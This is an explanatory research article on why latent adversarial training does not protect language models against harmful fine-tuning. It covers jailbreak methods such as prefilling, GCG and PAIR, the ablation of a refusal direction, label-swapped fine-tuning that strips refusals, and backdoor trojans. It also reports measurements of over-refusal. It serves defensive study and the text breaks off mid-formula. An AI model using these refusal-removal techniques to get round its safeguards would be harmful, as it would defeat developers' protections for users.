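# Why robustness to bounded activation perturbations does not imply robustness to fine-tuning

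## Two ways to change a model: its activations or its weights

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. Someone who wants a model to comply anyway can reword the request, change the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt (its activations), or change the stored parameters that determine how it computes them (its weights). Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to keep its safe behaviour when an attacker shifts its activations by a limited amount. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on new examples. A model that withstands the activation shifts can still lose its safe behaviour after brief fine-tuning.

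### Layers, activations and weights

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It begins by turning each token into a long vector of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that recurs in experiments on this subject, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the running vector at a token position, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result back:

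new h = h + F(h; θ)

Here h is the activation, F the layer's computation and θ the weights. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so anything inserted at layer 8 stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A model computes new activations for every prompt, but its weights, billions of numbers in all, stay the same until someone trains it again.

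We can split a model in two at a chosen layer, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) does. The lower part, f, turns a prompt x into activations f(x; θ). The upper part, g, turns those activations into output, so the whole model is g(f(x; θ); θ). An activation perturbation adds a vector δ at the split, which makes the output g(f(x; θ) + δ; θ). The weights θ do not change, and the layers above the split compute from the shifted activations.

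Fine-tuning changes the weights θ. Someone collects prompts with the responses they want, measures how badly the model predicts those responses (the loss), and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this many times, with a setting called the learning rate scaling each step. The final weights are θ + Δθ, where Δθ is the weight update. Developers use the same procedure to make models safe. Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In the version that Sheshadri and colleagues used, one part of the loss makes the refusal more likely and another makes the harmful answer less likely. An attacker can swap the labels so that fine-tuning makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely.

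Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, leaves each chosen weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many. The model then runs on W + BA, so LoRA is still a weight change, but one restricted to low rank. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists LoRA among the methods that have made such modifications widely accessible.

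### Who can make which change

An ordinary user of a chat service can only send inputs, and these can't produce every possible activation. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that a network has internal states that no real input leads to.

A customer of a fine-tuning service has more influence over the model. In the classic arrangement, the customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the weights never leave the provider's machines, so the provider can screen the data or refuse the job. It is unclear how common this arrangement will remain. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Other services give customers more control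 over training. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service where customers bring their own data, training code, loss and rewards, and the company supplies the hardware.

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model or obtained a leaked one can modify it without supervision. They can add a δ at any layer, train the model for as long as they like, or rewrite its architecture. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "tampering" for modifications of either activations or weights. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model to a harmless task and unintentionally weakens its refusals.

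Security researchers describe these differences with a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make. A claim that a model is robust has no definite meaning until someone specifies that set. For defences against fine-tuning, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further* that timing also matters. The defender acts once, before release, and the attacker, who has the defended weights, then chooses how much to train.

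### The two claims as formulas

Both claims need a measure of safety. Let harm(x, y) be a score for how harmful the output y is as a response to input x, and let φ be the highest score that the defender will accept. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which set out a formal framework for these attacks, also lets the defender choose φ. StrongREJECT, an automated grader that many of the experiments use, could serve as the harm function. It scores responses from 0 to 1 according to how far they comply with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they are.

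Activation robustness at radius ε is then the claim that, for every input x and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

harm(x, g(f(x; θ) + δ; θ)) ≤ φ

The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε confines δ to a norm ball, the set of all perturbations whose length is at most ε. Casper and colleagues put the same constraint on the attacker in their training objective. The claim depends on the choice of layer and on how one measures length. It can also be extended to several layers, as Sheshadri and colleagues do by perturbing them at once and giving each its own ε. The claim covers every δ in the ball, including the worst one. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains models under random perturbations of a hidden layer, and good behaviour under random shifts is a weaker property than good behaviour under the worst shift. Experiments on large models cannot try every δ, so they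 normally use the worst one that a search finds, and passing such a test is evidence for the claim but does not prove it.

Fine-tuning robustness within a budget B is the claim that, for every input x and every weight update Δθ in R(B),

harm(x, g(f(x; θ + Δθ); θ + Δθ)) ≤ φ

R(B) is the set of updates that training can reach from θ within the budget, which covers the data, the number of steps and the learning rate. It includes updates from unfinished runs, since an attacker may stop at any step. This follows *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which requires the model's harmfulness to stay at or below φ at every training step. In that framework, resistance is strong if the model never crosses the threshold, however many steps the attacker takes, and weak if crossing it takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. *Representation Noising* (2024), which proposes a defence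 against harmful fine-tuning, aims for weak resistance by trying to maximise the minimum number of steps a successful attack needs. Recent work also tends to claim weak resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, describes its method as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

The set R(B) looks nothing like a ball of activations. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the update after T steps is

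Δθ = −η (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)

where each G is the gradient of the loss on that step's batch of examples. If no gradient is longer than G_max, then ‖Δθ‖ ≤ η · T · G_max. The budget therefore limits how far the weights can travel. It contains no ε, and by itself it puts no limit of that size on how far the activations move.

Calling a model "robust to fine-tuning" is close to meaningless without a stated budget, because budgets differ enormously between studies. Che and colleagues limited their fine-tuning attacks to 16 gradient steps and at most 128 examples, whereas Zloczower and colleagues trained on 9,000 harmful prompt–response pairs for three passes. An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, tabulates earlier attacks and warns that models, data, batch sizes and other settings vary too much for easy comparison.

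An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and useful, but fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if it lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its original value. This excludes from R(B) the updates that leave the model too damaged to be useful.

When ε = 0 and the budget is zero steps, both claims mean only that the unmodified model is safe. When ε and the budget are very large, we can't expect either claim to hold. If some activation can still make the upper layers write harmful text, a large enough ε lets the attacker set that activation. A large enough budget lets the attacker train a new model from scratch, a case that *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* explicitly excludes. The interesting cases are in between, where ε is the size that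 LAT uses and the budget is a number of steps that a real attacker could realistically run.

### What "does not imply" means

Activation robustness implies fine-tuning robustness only if, for all weights θ, the second formula holds at B whenever the first holds at ε. A single θ that satisfies the first and violates the second is enough to refute the implication.

In the definition of activation robustness, f and g both run on the released weights θ. Fine-tuning robustness is defined with both running on θ + Δθ, and activation robustness places no condition on a model with those weights. To derive fine-tuning robustness from activation robustness, one would have to show that every weight update allowed by the fine-tuning definition has the same effect on the output as some δ inside the ball. That may be true of some updates, but it doesn't follow from the definitions.

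The two properties can still be strongly correlated. Imagine 100 models, of which 45 have both kinds of robustness, 45 have neither, 5 have only activation robustness and 5 have only fine-tuning robustness. The correlation is 0.8, but activation robustness does not imply fine-tuning robustness, because 5 models withstand activation shifts and fail under fine-tuning. An implication can also hold when the correlation is weak. If only one of the 100 models had activation robustness, and it was among 50 with fine-tuning robustness, the implication would hold for the group, but the correlation would be only 0.1.

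The invented numbers are loosely realistic. Across 65 models and 11 attacks, Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns account for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked, though the leading pattern seemed to separate harmful fine-tuning from the other attacks. All 65 models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the figure may not hold for other model families. Even a much stronger relationship would not mean that robustness to bounded activation perturbations implies robustness to fine-tuning.

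Which of the two facts matters depends on the decision. A researcher with twenty candidate defences and little computing time can sensibly use activation attacks to decide which to study first, because a correlation is enough for ranking. A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know whether that model will stay safe after fine-tuning, and it could be one of the 5. A company that keeps its weights secure and offers no fine-tuning may not need fine-tuning robustness.

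People may treat a test result from one setting as if it held in another. Hossain and colleagues observe that developers often evaluate safety only on the original aligned model, even when others will be free to modify it. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering attacks. Adding activation attacks to such a programme would make it stricter, but people could then mistake a good result for evidence that the model is safe to release. Sheshadri and colleagues have put LAT-trained models online, where anyone can download and fine-tune them. Casper and colleagues never offered LAT as protection against people who fine-tune a downloaded model. Their stated threat model excludes attackers with access to a model's internal activations, and they aimed to prepare models for harmful inputs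 that developers had failed to foresee.

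## What latent adversarial training defends against

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations during training, although the expected attackers can only send text. Casper and colleagues write that the threat is "not an attacker that has access to the latent space" (the set of possible activations). They were concerned about unforeseen inputs, including new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and trojans (hidden triggers planted through the training data). Developers struggle to find such inputs by searching through text. Casper and colleagues hypothesised that the same failures would be easier to provoke by perturbing the activations, which represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form.

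We can write the reasoning in symbols. Take a known harmful prompt x and an unforeseen prompt x′ with the same number of tokens. Processing x′ instead of x shifts the activations at the split by

δ = f(x′; θ) − f(x; θ)

The upper layers then receive f(x; θ) + δ, exactly as if someone had processed x and added δ. Suppose the model starts its reply to x with a refusal under every perturbation of length ε or less. If ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, it also starts its reply to x′ with a refusal, even though the developer has never seen x′. The same weights θ produce the activations for both x and x′, so the argument covers a change of prompt but does not yet cover a change of weights.

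Latent adversarial training was used on image classifiers before it was used on chatbots. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) started with classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to cause the largest possible error. These networks withstood altered images fairly well, but small changes to their hidden-layer activations still caused many mistakes. After two more passes through the training data with those activations perturbed, accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 53.8%, compared with 47.1% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial training.

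### The training loop

Each round of LAT has two stages. A search procedure first looks for the most damaging perturbation while the weights stay fixed. An update then changes the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of that perturbation. In the version that Casper and colleagues used, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(xᵢ; θ) + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the desired output for prompt xᵢ, L is the loss on that output, and each training example has its own perturbation δᵢ.

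The usual method for the inner search is projected gradient descent. The procedure adds the current δ to the activations, runs the upper layers and measures the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which gives the direction of fastest change, and moves δ a small step that way. If the new δ is longer than ε, the procedure shrinks it back to the surface of the ball without changing its direction:

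δ ← δ · ε / ‖δ‖

For example, if ε = 6 and a step leaves δ at length 7.5, the search multiplies δ by 0.8 to bring its length back to 6. After a fixed number of steps, the search ends, and the weight update follows the gradient with respect to θ while holding δ constant. The next round needs a new search because the worst perturbation for the old weights may be harmless to the new ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings of 16 search steps, then 4 weight updates, with 500 training steps in all. Because of the search, LAT takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that their full method requires about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone.

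### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The objective above is untargeted. The search raises the loss on the desired response by any means available, so a perturbation that makes the model produce gibberish counts as a success just as much as one that makes it explain how to build a weapon. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version for language models, in which the search tries to bring about a particular harmful response. Each training example consists of a prompt, a refusal y_safe and a harmful answer y_harm. Writing P(y) for the probability that the perturbed model assigns to y, the search minimises

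L_attack = −log P(y_harm) − log(1 − P(y_safe))

and the weight update minimises

L_defence = −log P(y_safe) − log(1 − P(y_harm))

plus a term for harmless requests. The second loss is the first with the labels swapped.

Suppose, for illustration, that the unperturbed model assigns probability 0.9 to the refusal and 0.01 to the harmful answer. L_attack is then 6.9 and L_defence is 0.12, so the weight update would have almost nothing to correct. Now suppose the search finds a δ that changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5. L_attack falls to 0.9 and L_defence rises to 2.3, so the update has a large error to correct.

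Neither of these two opposing losses is exactly the negative of the other, so targeted LAT in this form is only loosely a min-max problem. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses a single objective, the loss on the harmless answer minus the loss on the harmful one, which the search maximises and the weight update minimises.

The term for harmless requests keeps the model useful. For Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues penalised differences between the new and original models' output probabilities on ordinary conversations, with no perturbation applied. Without a term like this, a model could lower L_defence by refusing everything.

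In tests, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT, or slightly worse, against most jailbreaks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG (both described below). However, targeted LAT requires developers to supply examples of the behaviour they want to prevent, which moves it some way from the original aim of guarding against failures that nobody has specified.

### The settings that define the threat model

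A developer who runs LAT chooses where to apply the perturbations and how large they may be. These choices determine which activation changes the model learns to withstand.

In the refusal experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at four layers spread through the network (8, 16, 24 and 30). They had found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one. At each layer, ε limited the perturbation's L2 norm (its Euclidean length).

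The perturbations were applied only at the prompt's token positions. The search for perturbations and the weight update use different responses to the same prompt, so they share only the prompt. The perturbations could affect the positions where the model writes its answer through attention, but the search could not change those positions directly. Adding a vector while the model is writing its answer is therefore a change the model was not trained against.

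The size of perturbations must be limited, since a large enough one could produce almost any output. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that perturbation size is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of limits and kept the ones that worked.

With images, a limit on the change to each pixel corresponds to something people can see. Activations have no such common scale, and they vary far more in some directions than in others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore call limiting perturbations to a round ball "arguably unnatural". In one unlearning experiment, they rescaled the space to even out the variation and also switched to LoRA. Unlearning was less thorough, but the model kept more of its general ability. Casper and colleagues also tried a normalised distance and saw no clear difference.

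Kumari and colleagues used a more principled rule for image classifiers. They measured the shift f(x′; θ) − f(x; θ) that real adversarial images produced in each hidden layer, and set ε for that layer in proportion to its size. To apply the rule to a language model, a developer would need a representative collection of jailbreaks, but LAT is meant to help with jailbreaks that no one has collected.

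Published values of ε are therefore hard to interpret on their own. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses 6.0 at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 at four layers in each of three other models. The first set-up doesn't necessarily train against an attack three times as strong, because the typical length of activations varies between models and layers.

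### What LAT gained

The best-known results come from Sheshadri and colleagues, who applied a combination of three methods to Llama-3-8B: refusal training, LAT, and adversarial training on the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer). They tested the model with six kinds of request or attack:

- direct harmful requests
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt
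- prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer
- AutoPrompt and GCG, which use gradients to find strings of tokens that make the model comply
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, here combined with GCG

| | Original model | Refusal training only | Refusal training, embedding training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
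| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |

The first six rows give the attack success rate, as judged by StrongREJECT, so lower is better. In the last row, higher is better. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

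In the Llama-3 experiment, the combined method cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 0.488 to 0.068 and of GCG from 0.197 to 0.009, while lowering the MMLU score by 2.5 points. Refusal training alone accounts for about 84% of each reduction. Adding embedding training and LAT halved the remaining success rate for prefilling and cut the remaining rate for GCG by about three quarters. The experiment did not test embedding training without LAT, so it is unclear how much of the additional gain came from LAT.

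Other researchers have since tested the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that latent adversarial training reduced the success rate of GCG from 27.1% to 9.1% and of PAIR from 29.9% to 20.7%. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, measured a fall from 39% to 9% for GCG and from 30% to 15% for PAIR. Both sets of results show a real improvement, but the model was more vulnerable in these tests than the original figures suggest.

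Published results also differ on whether the model has become overcautious. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, Yu and colleagues recorded 98% compliance, slightly more than for the original model, but Hu and colleagues found that the score fell from 0.660 to 0.444. The difference between the two XSTest results presumably comes from how each group selected and graded the prompts.

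Trojans match LAT's stated purpose more closely, since the developer doesn't know the input that causes the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appears in the prompt, and tried to remove this behaviour without using the keyword. They scored the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. For one keyword, the average score on prompts containing it was −6.95 at the start, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after preference training with LAT. They also applied LAT to unlearning, where it made removed knowledge somewhat harder to restore by retraining.

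Earlier experiments by Casper and colleagues, with untargeted LAT on Llama-2-7B, had less consistent results. On one dataset, LAT removed trojans better than embedding training did, and on another it did worse. In some configurations, both methods entrenched the trojan further.

### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

Success against jailbreaks leaves open what has changed inside the model. Researchers have found that refusal in many chat models depends heavily on a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, they subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones and rescale the result to a vector r̂ of length 1. An attacker with access to the activations can then remove that component from every activation h:

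h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

This operation, called ablation, often makes a model comply with requests that it would otherwise refuse.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how LAT affects the refusal direction. They compared the standard Llama-2-7B chat model with a version given embedding adversarial training and another given untargeted LAT at layer 4. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they computed the difference in activations and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in those differences. The two leading directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the LAT model, compared with roughly 54% in the standard model and 49% in the one with embedding training. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions.

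They then ablated the refusal direction in all layers and at all token positions, and sent each model 520 harmful requests. With a direction computed from its own activations, the LAT model refused 16.9% of them, the standard model 20.4%, and the model with embedding training 38.1%. The confidence intervals for the LAT and standard models overlap, so this is weak evidence that LAT made the model easier to attack than the standard one, but good evidence that LAT protected the model less than embedding training did. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three models. LAT seems to have given the model a cleaner representation of refusal, which someone with access to the activations can remove.

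Yu and colleagues got a similar result with targeted LAT on Llama-3-8B. Ablation succeeded in 53.3% of cases on the original model and in 45.0% on the LAT model. Their own method, which performs the ablation during training, lowered this to 10.4%.

None of this contradicts the jailbreak results, because ablation shifts an activation by |r̂ · h|, a length that depends on the prompt and not on the developer's ε, and acts at layers and token positions that LAT did not perturb. But it does show that a LAT model can fail with its weights unchanged when its activations are changed in ways that differ from those in training. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour.

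### Perturbations that the search misses

Even within the ball, LAT trains only on the perturbations its search finds. Projected gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss and may stop at a δ far from the worst one. The loss at that point is a lower bound on the maximum in the objective, so a model can reach a low training loss while a more damaging perturbation of the same length remains.

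The search may not reach the edge of the ball. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, the search updates δ for 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If δ starts at zero and the steps are plain gradient steps, its final length is at most 0.016 times the length of the longest gradient, so reaching the limit of 6.0 would require a gradient of length 375 or more. Unless the gradients are that long or the implementation rescales them, ε overstates the size of the perturbations the model was trained against. Hu and colleagues dropped the radius from their method, which perturbs embeddings, and limited the attack by the number of search steps instead.

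A weak search causes a similar problem in testing, where it makes a defence look better than it is. The history of circuit breakers is a good example. This defence, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced, also works on activations but involves no search for perturbations. It trains the model on harmful text so that its activations at certain layers (10 and 20 in their experiments) point in a direction unrelated to the one they had in the original model. The loss is

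max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. The intention is that the model will lose its thread once it begins a harmful answer, whatever prompt led it there.

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers with an attack that optimises the input embeddings directly, with no limit on their size. Circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate from 92.1% to 15.7% on a Mistral-7B model and from 80.4% to 9.6% on a Llama-3-8B model. Shortly afterwards, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, ran a stronger version of the same attack. Changing the optimiser and the starting point raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also generated 20 responses per request during the attack,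 and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful, both rates rose to 100% without any tuning of settings.

Schwinn and Geisler's attack has no ε bound, so we can't tell from the result whether circuit breakers hold within a particular ε-ball, and they did not test LAT. They also note that the attack is unrealistically strong for proprietary models, whose users can't set the embeddings. It matters more for open-weight models. The result is also a reason to interpret a low attack success rate against LAT with caution, because the defended models were the same in both tests and only the quality of the search had changed.

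### Prompts that the training data do not cover

Even a perfect search for perturbations would leave some prompts uncovered. The LAT objective sums over the training prompts, so it prepares the model only for perturbations within ε of those prompts' activations. By the earlier argument, a new prompt x′ is safe if its activations lie within ε of some training prompt's activations, but many prompts may not be that close.

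The University of Oxford's *Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training*, a description of a student project, points out that the perturbation ball includes activations no prompt can produce, and that training against them may use up capacity and harm general performance. The ball also leaves out the activations that genuinely new attacks produce.

Hu and colleagues treat these two weaknesses of adversarial training as separate errors. The first arises when the search misses the worst perturbation, and the second when the training prompts don't represent the prompts people will send. To test for the second, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, not just continue it. They gave it the beginning of a harmful answer and had it write prompts that would naturally lead to it. These prompts read like ordinary language and often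 work on models other than the one they were written for.

Attacks that resample random variations of a prompt succeeded 0% of the time against the LAT version of Llama-3-8B, compared with 99% against the original model. But the natural prompts from the diffusion model succeeded 94% of the time, almost as often as against the original (98%). They also succeeded 88% of the time against embedding adversarial training and 92% against circuit breakers.

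Hu and colleagues then trained models on prompts of this kind. With the new prompts alone, the success rate of the natural prompts fell to 23%, but random variations still succeeded 88% of the time. When they added embedding perturbations, the rates were 32% and 0%. Each remedy mainly fixed the problem it targeted, which supports the view that the two errors are distinct.

The coverage problem also applies to the kinds of harm in the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection in the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. For instance, a model trained only on cybercrime generalised less well than one trained on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities.

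## When a weight change amounts to an activation change

Extending the argument for latent adversarial training from new prompts to new weights requires finding an activation perturbation δ that has the same effect on the output as the new weights, and showing that δ lies within the radius used in training. When only one weight matrix changes, one line of algebra gives δ.

### The shift that a weight change produces

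Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Let x be the vector that enters a matrix W (so x is not a whole prompt here). If fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, then

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔW·x = Wx + δ, where δ = ΔW·x

The new matrix produces the old output plus δ. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank fine-tuning, writes the trained layer's output as W₀x + BAx, with BAx as δ. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) uses the same identity to motivate training on activation perturbations as a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

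The length of the shift depends on both ΔW and x:

‖δ‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖x‖

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector. If ‖ΔW‖ = 0.05 and ‖x‖ = 40, the output moves by at most 2. It moves that far only if x points in the direction that ΔW stretches most, and it doesn't move at all if x is orthogonal to every row of ΔW.

Tiny changes to individual weights can add up to a large shift. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) prove that if no weight in the last layer of a simple classifier changes by more than e, the gap between two classes' scores changes by at most 2e times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. That sum grows with the number of inputs. With 4,096 inputs of average absolute value 1, changing every weight by 0.001 can move each score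 by about 4.1. For changes in earlier layers, their bound also grows with the size of the later weight matrices.

Because δ = ΔW·x depends on x, it differs from one token to the next. A change to a layer's bias (a constant vector that some layers add to their output) shifts the output by the same amount for every input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, cover both cases with one formula, Δh = ΔW·h + Δb. Ordinary fine-tuning can change W and b, LoRA usually changes only W, and a steering vector (a fixed vector added to activations to influence behaviour) is equivalent to a change in b. They applied all three to a single layer in two chat models and varied the strength. All three produced similar curves, in which the model's leaning towards the target concept rose steadily and then levelled off, while the quality of its text was best near zero strength and declined as the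 change grew.

### The weight change that produces a given shift

The algebra also works in the other direction. Suppose an attacker wants a particular shift δ on a particular non-zero input x. This update delivers it:

ΔW = δxᵀ / ‖x‖²

The matrix δxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to δ because xᵀx = ‖x‖². Each of its rows is a multiple of xᵀ, so it has rank one, and even the smallest LoRA can represent it.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that no smaller update works, if we measure size by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Take any other matrix M with Mx = δ. The difference M − ΔW sends x to zero, so all its rows are orthogonal to x, whereas the rows of ΔW are multiples of x. By Pythagoras,

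‖M‖² = ‖ΔW‖² + ‖M − ΔW‖²

which is larger than ‖ΔW‖². The smallest update has norm ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖, so a given shift takes a smaller weight change when the input is long.

For a worked example, let x = (3, 4) and δ = (1, 0). Then ‖x‖² = 25, and ΔW has first row (0.12, 0.16) and second row (0, 0). Its norm is 0.2. The attacker designed it for one input, but the model applies it to all of them:

| Input | Shift | Length of shift | Inside a ball of radius 1? |
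|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| (6, 8) | (2, 0) | 2 | No |
| (4, −3) | (0, 0) | 0 | Yes |
| (−3, −4) | (−1, 0) | 1 | Yes |

If a weight update produces an activation change just inside the ball on the input (3, 4), it produces a change twice as large on (6, 8), which falls outside the ball. The same update has no effect on (4, −3), which is orthogonal to (3, 4), and it shifts the activation in the opposite direction on (−3, −4).

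Real models limit the first effect in some places. Llama-3-8B rescales vectors to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward step, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) would become the same vector before reaching the step's first matrices. It doesn't rescale the inputs to each step's final matrix, whose output is added to the residual stream, and those inputs can vary in length.

A perturbation can also come before a matrix instead of after it. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, consider perturbations that are a linear function of the activation, A·h for some fixed matrix A. The next weight matrix then receives h + A·h, and

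W(h + A·h) = (W + WA)h

so the perturbation has the same effect as adding WA to the weights. This requires the same A for every activation. Latent adversarial training makes no such requirement of its perturbations.

### One update for many inputs

An attacker who fine-tunes a model can't compute a new ΔW for each input. Write the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the desired shifts as the columns of D. The attacker needs a single ΔW with

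ΔW·X = D

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give the condition for an exact solution, which is that any linear relation among the inputs must also hold among the shifts. If one input is the sum of two others, for instance, its shift must be the sum of theirs. When the condition holds, the smallest solution is D·X⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. If only k of the inputs need a shift, this solution has rank at most k.

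In the example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal, so the attacker can choose their shifts independently. A ΔW with rows (0.12, 0.16) and (0.16, −0.12) shifts them by (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively. But the input (7, 1) is the sum of the two, so its shift must be (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and falls outside the ball of radius 1 that contains the other two shifts.

Changing a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix can independently shift the outputs for at most 4,096 input vectors, and 21 prompts of 200 tokens each supply 4,200. Even with two prompts, a weight change can't produce every combination of shifts. Two prompts that open with the same words have identical activations over those words, because later tokens can't affect earlier positions. A weight change must therefore shift those activations identically in both prompts, while a direct edit to the activations can differ between them.

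Shifting similar inputs in different directions can also require a very large update. Suppose an attacker wants to shift (3, 4) by (1, 0) and (3, 4.1) by (−1, 0). The only update that does this has (27, −20) as its first row and zeros in the second. Its norm is 33.6, compared with 0.2 for the original update, and it shifts (4, −3) by 168, so a model with that update would probably be useless.

Attackers may not need such complicated combinations of shifts, though. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They put a rank-64 LoRA in one layer and computed the shift ΔW·x at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the shifts lay along a single line. When they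 replaced the LoRA with one fixed vector along that line, the model kept much of what it had learned, though less reliably.

None of these tasks involved removing a model's refusals. But since refusal often depends on a single direction, a harmful fine-tuning run might also achieve much of its effect by shifting activations in roughly the same way on every prompt. In that case, having to use the same weight update for all prompts would not limit the attacker much.

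### Changes in several matrices

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices, and changes in early ones alter the inputs to later ones. For two matrices in a row,

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂ΔW₁x + ΔW₂W₁x + ΔW₂ΔW₁x

The final term appears only when both matrices change. Real layers also have nonlinear steps between the matrices, which rule out a simple formula like this one.

We can still define the total shift at any layer, or drift, as the activation after fine-tuning minus the activation before it, on the same input. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, use this difference as a theoretical target for steering methods. Adding the drift to the original model's activation at a layer gives exactly the fine-tuned model's activation, so any weight change before that layer amounts to an activation change there. But the drift can be of any length,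 and it generally differs for every input.

It matters where the shift goes. In Llama and many similar models, the feed-forward step computes

W_d(φ(W_g·h) ⊙ W_u·h)

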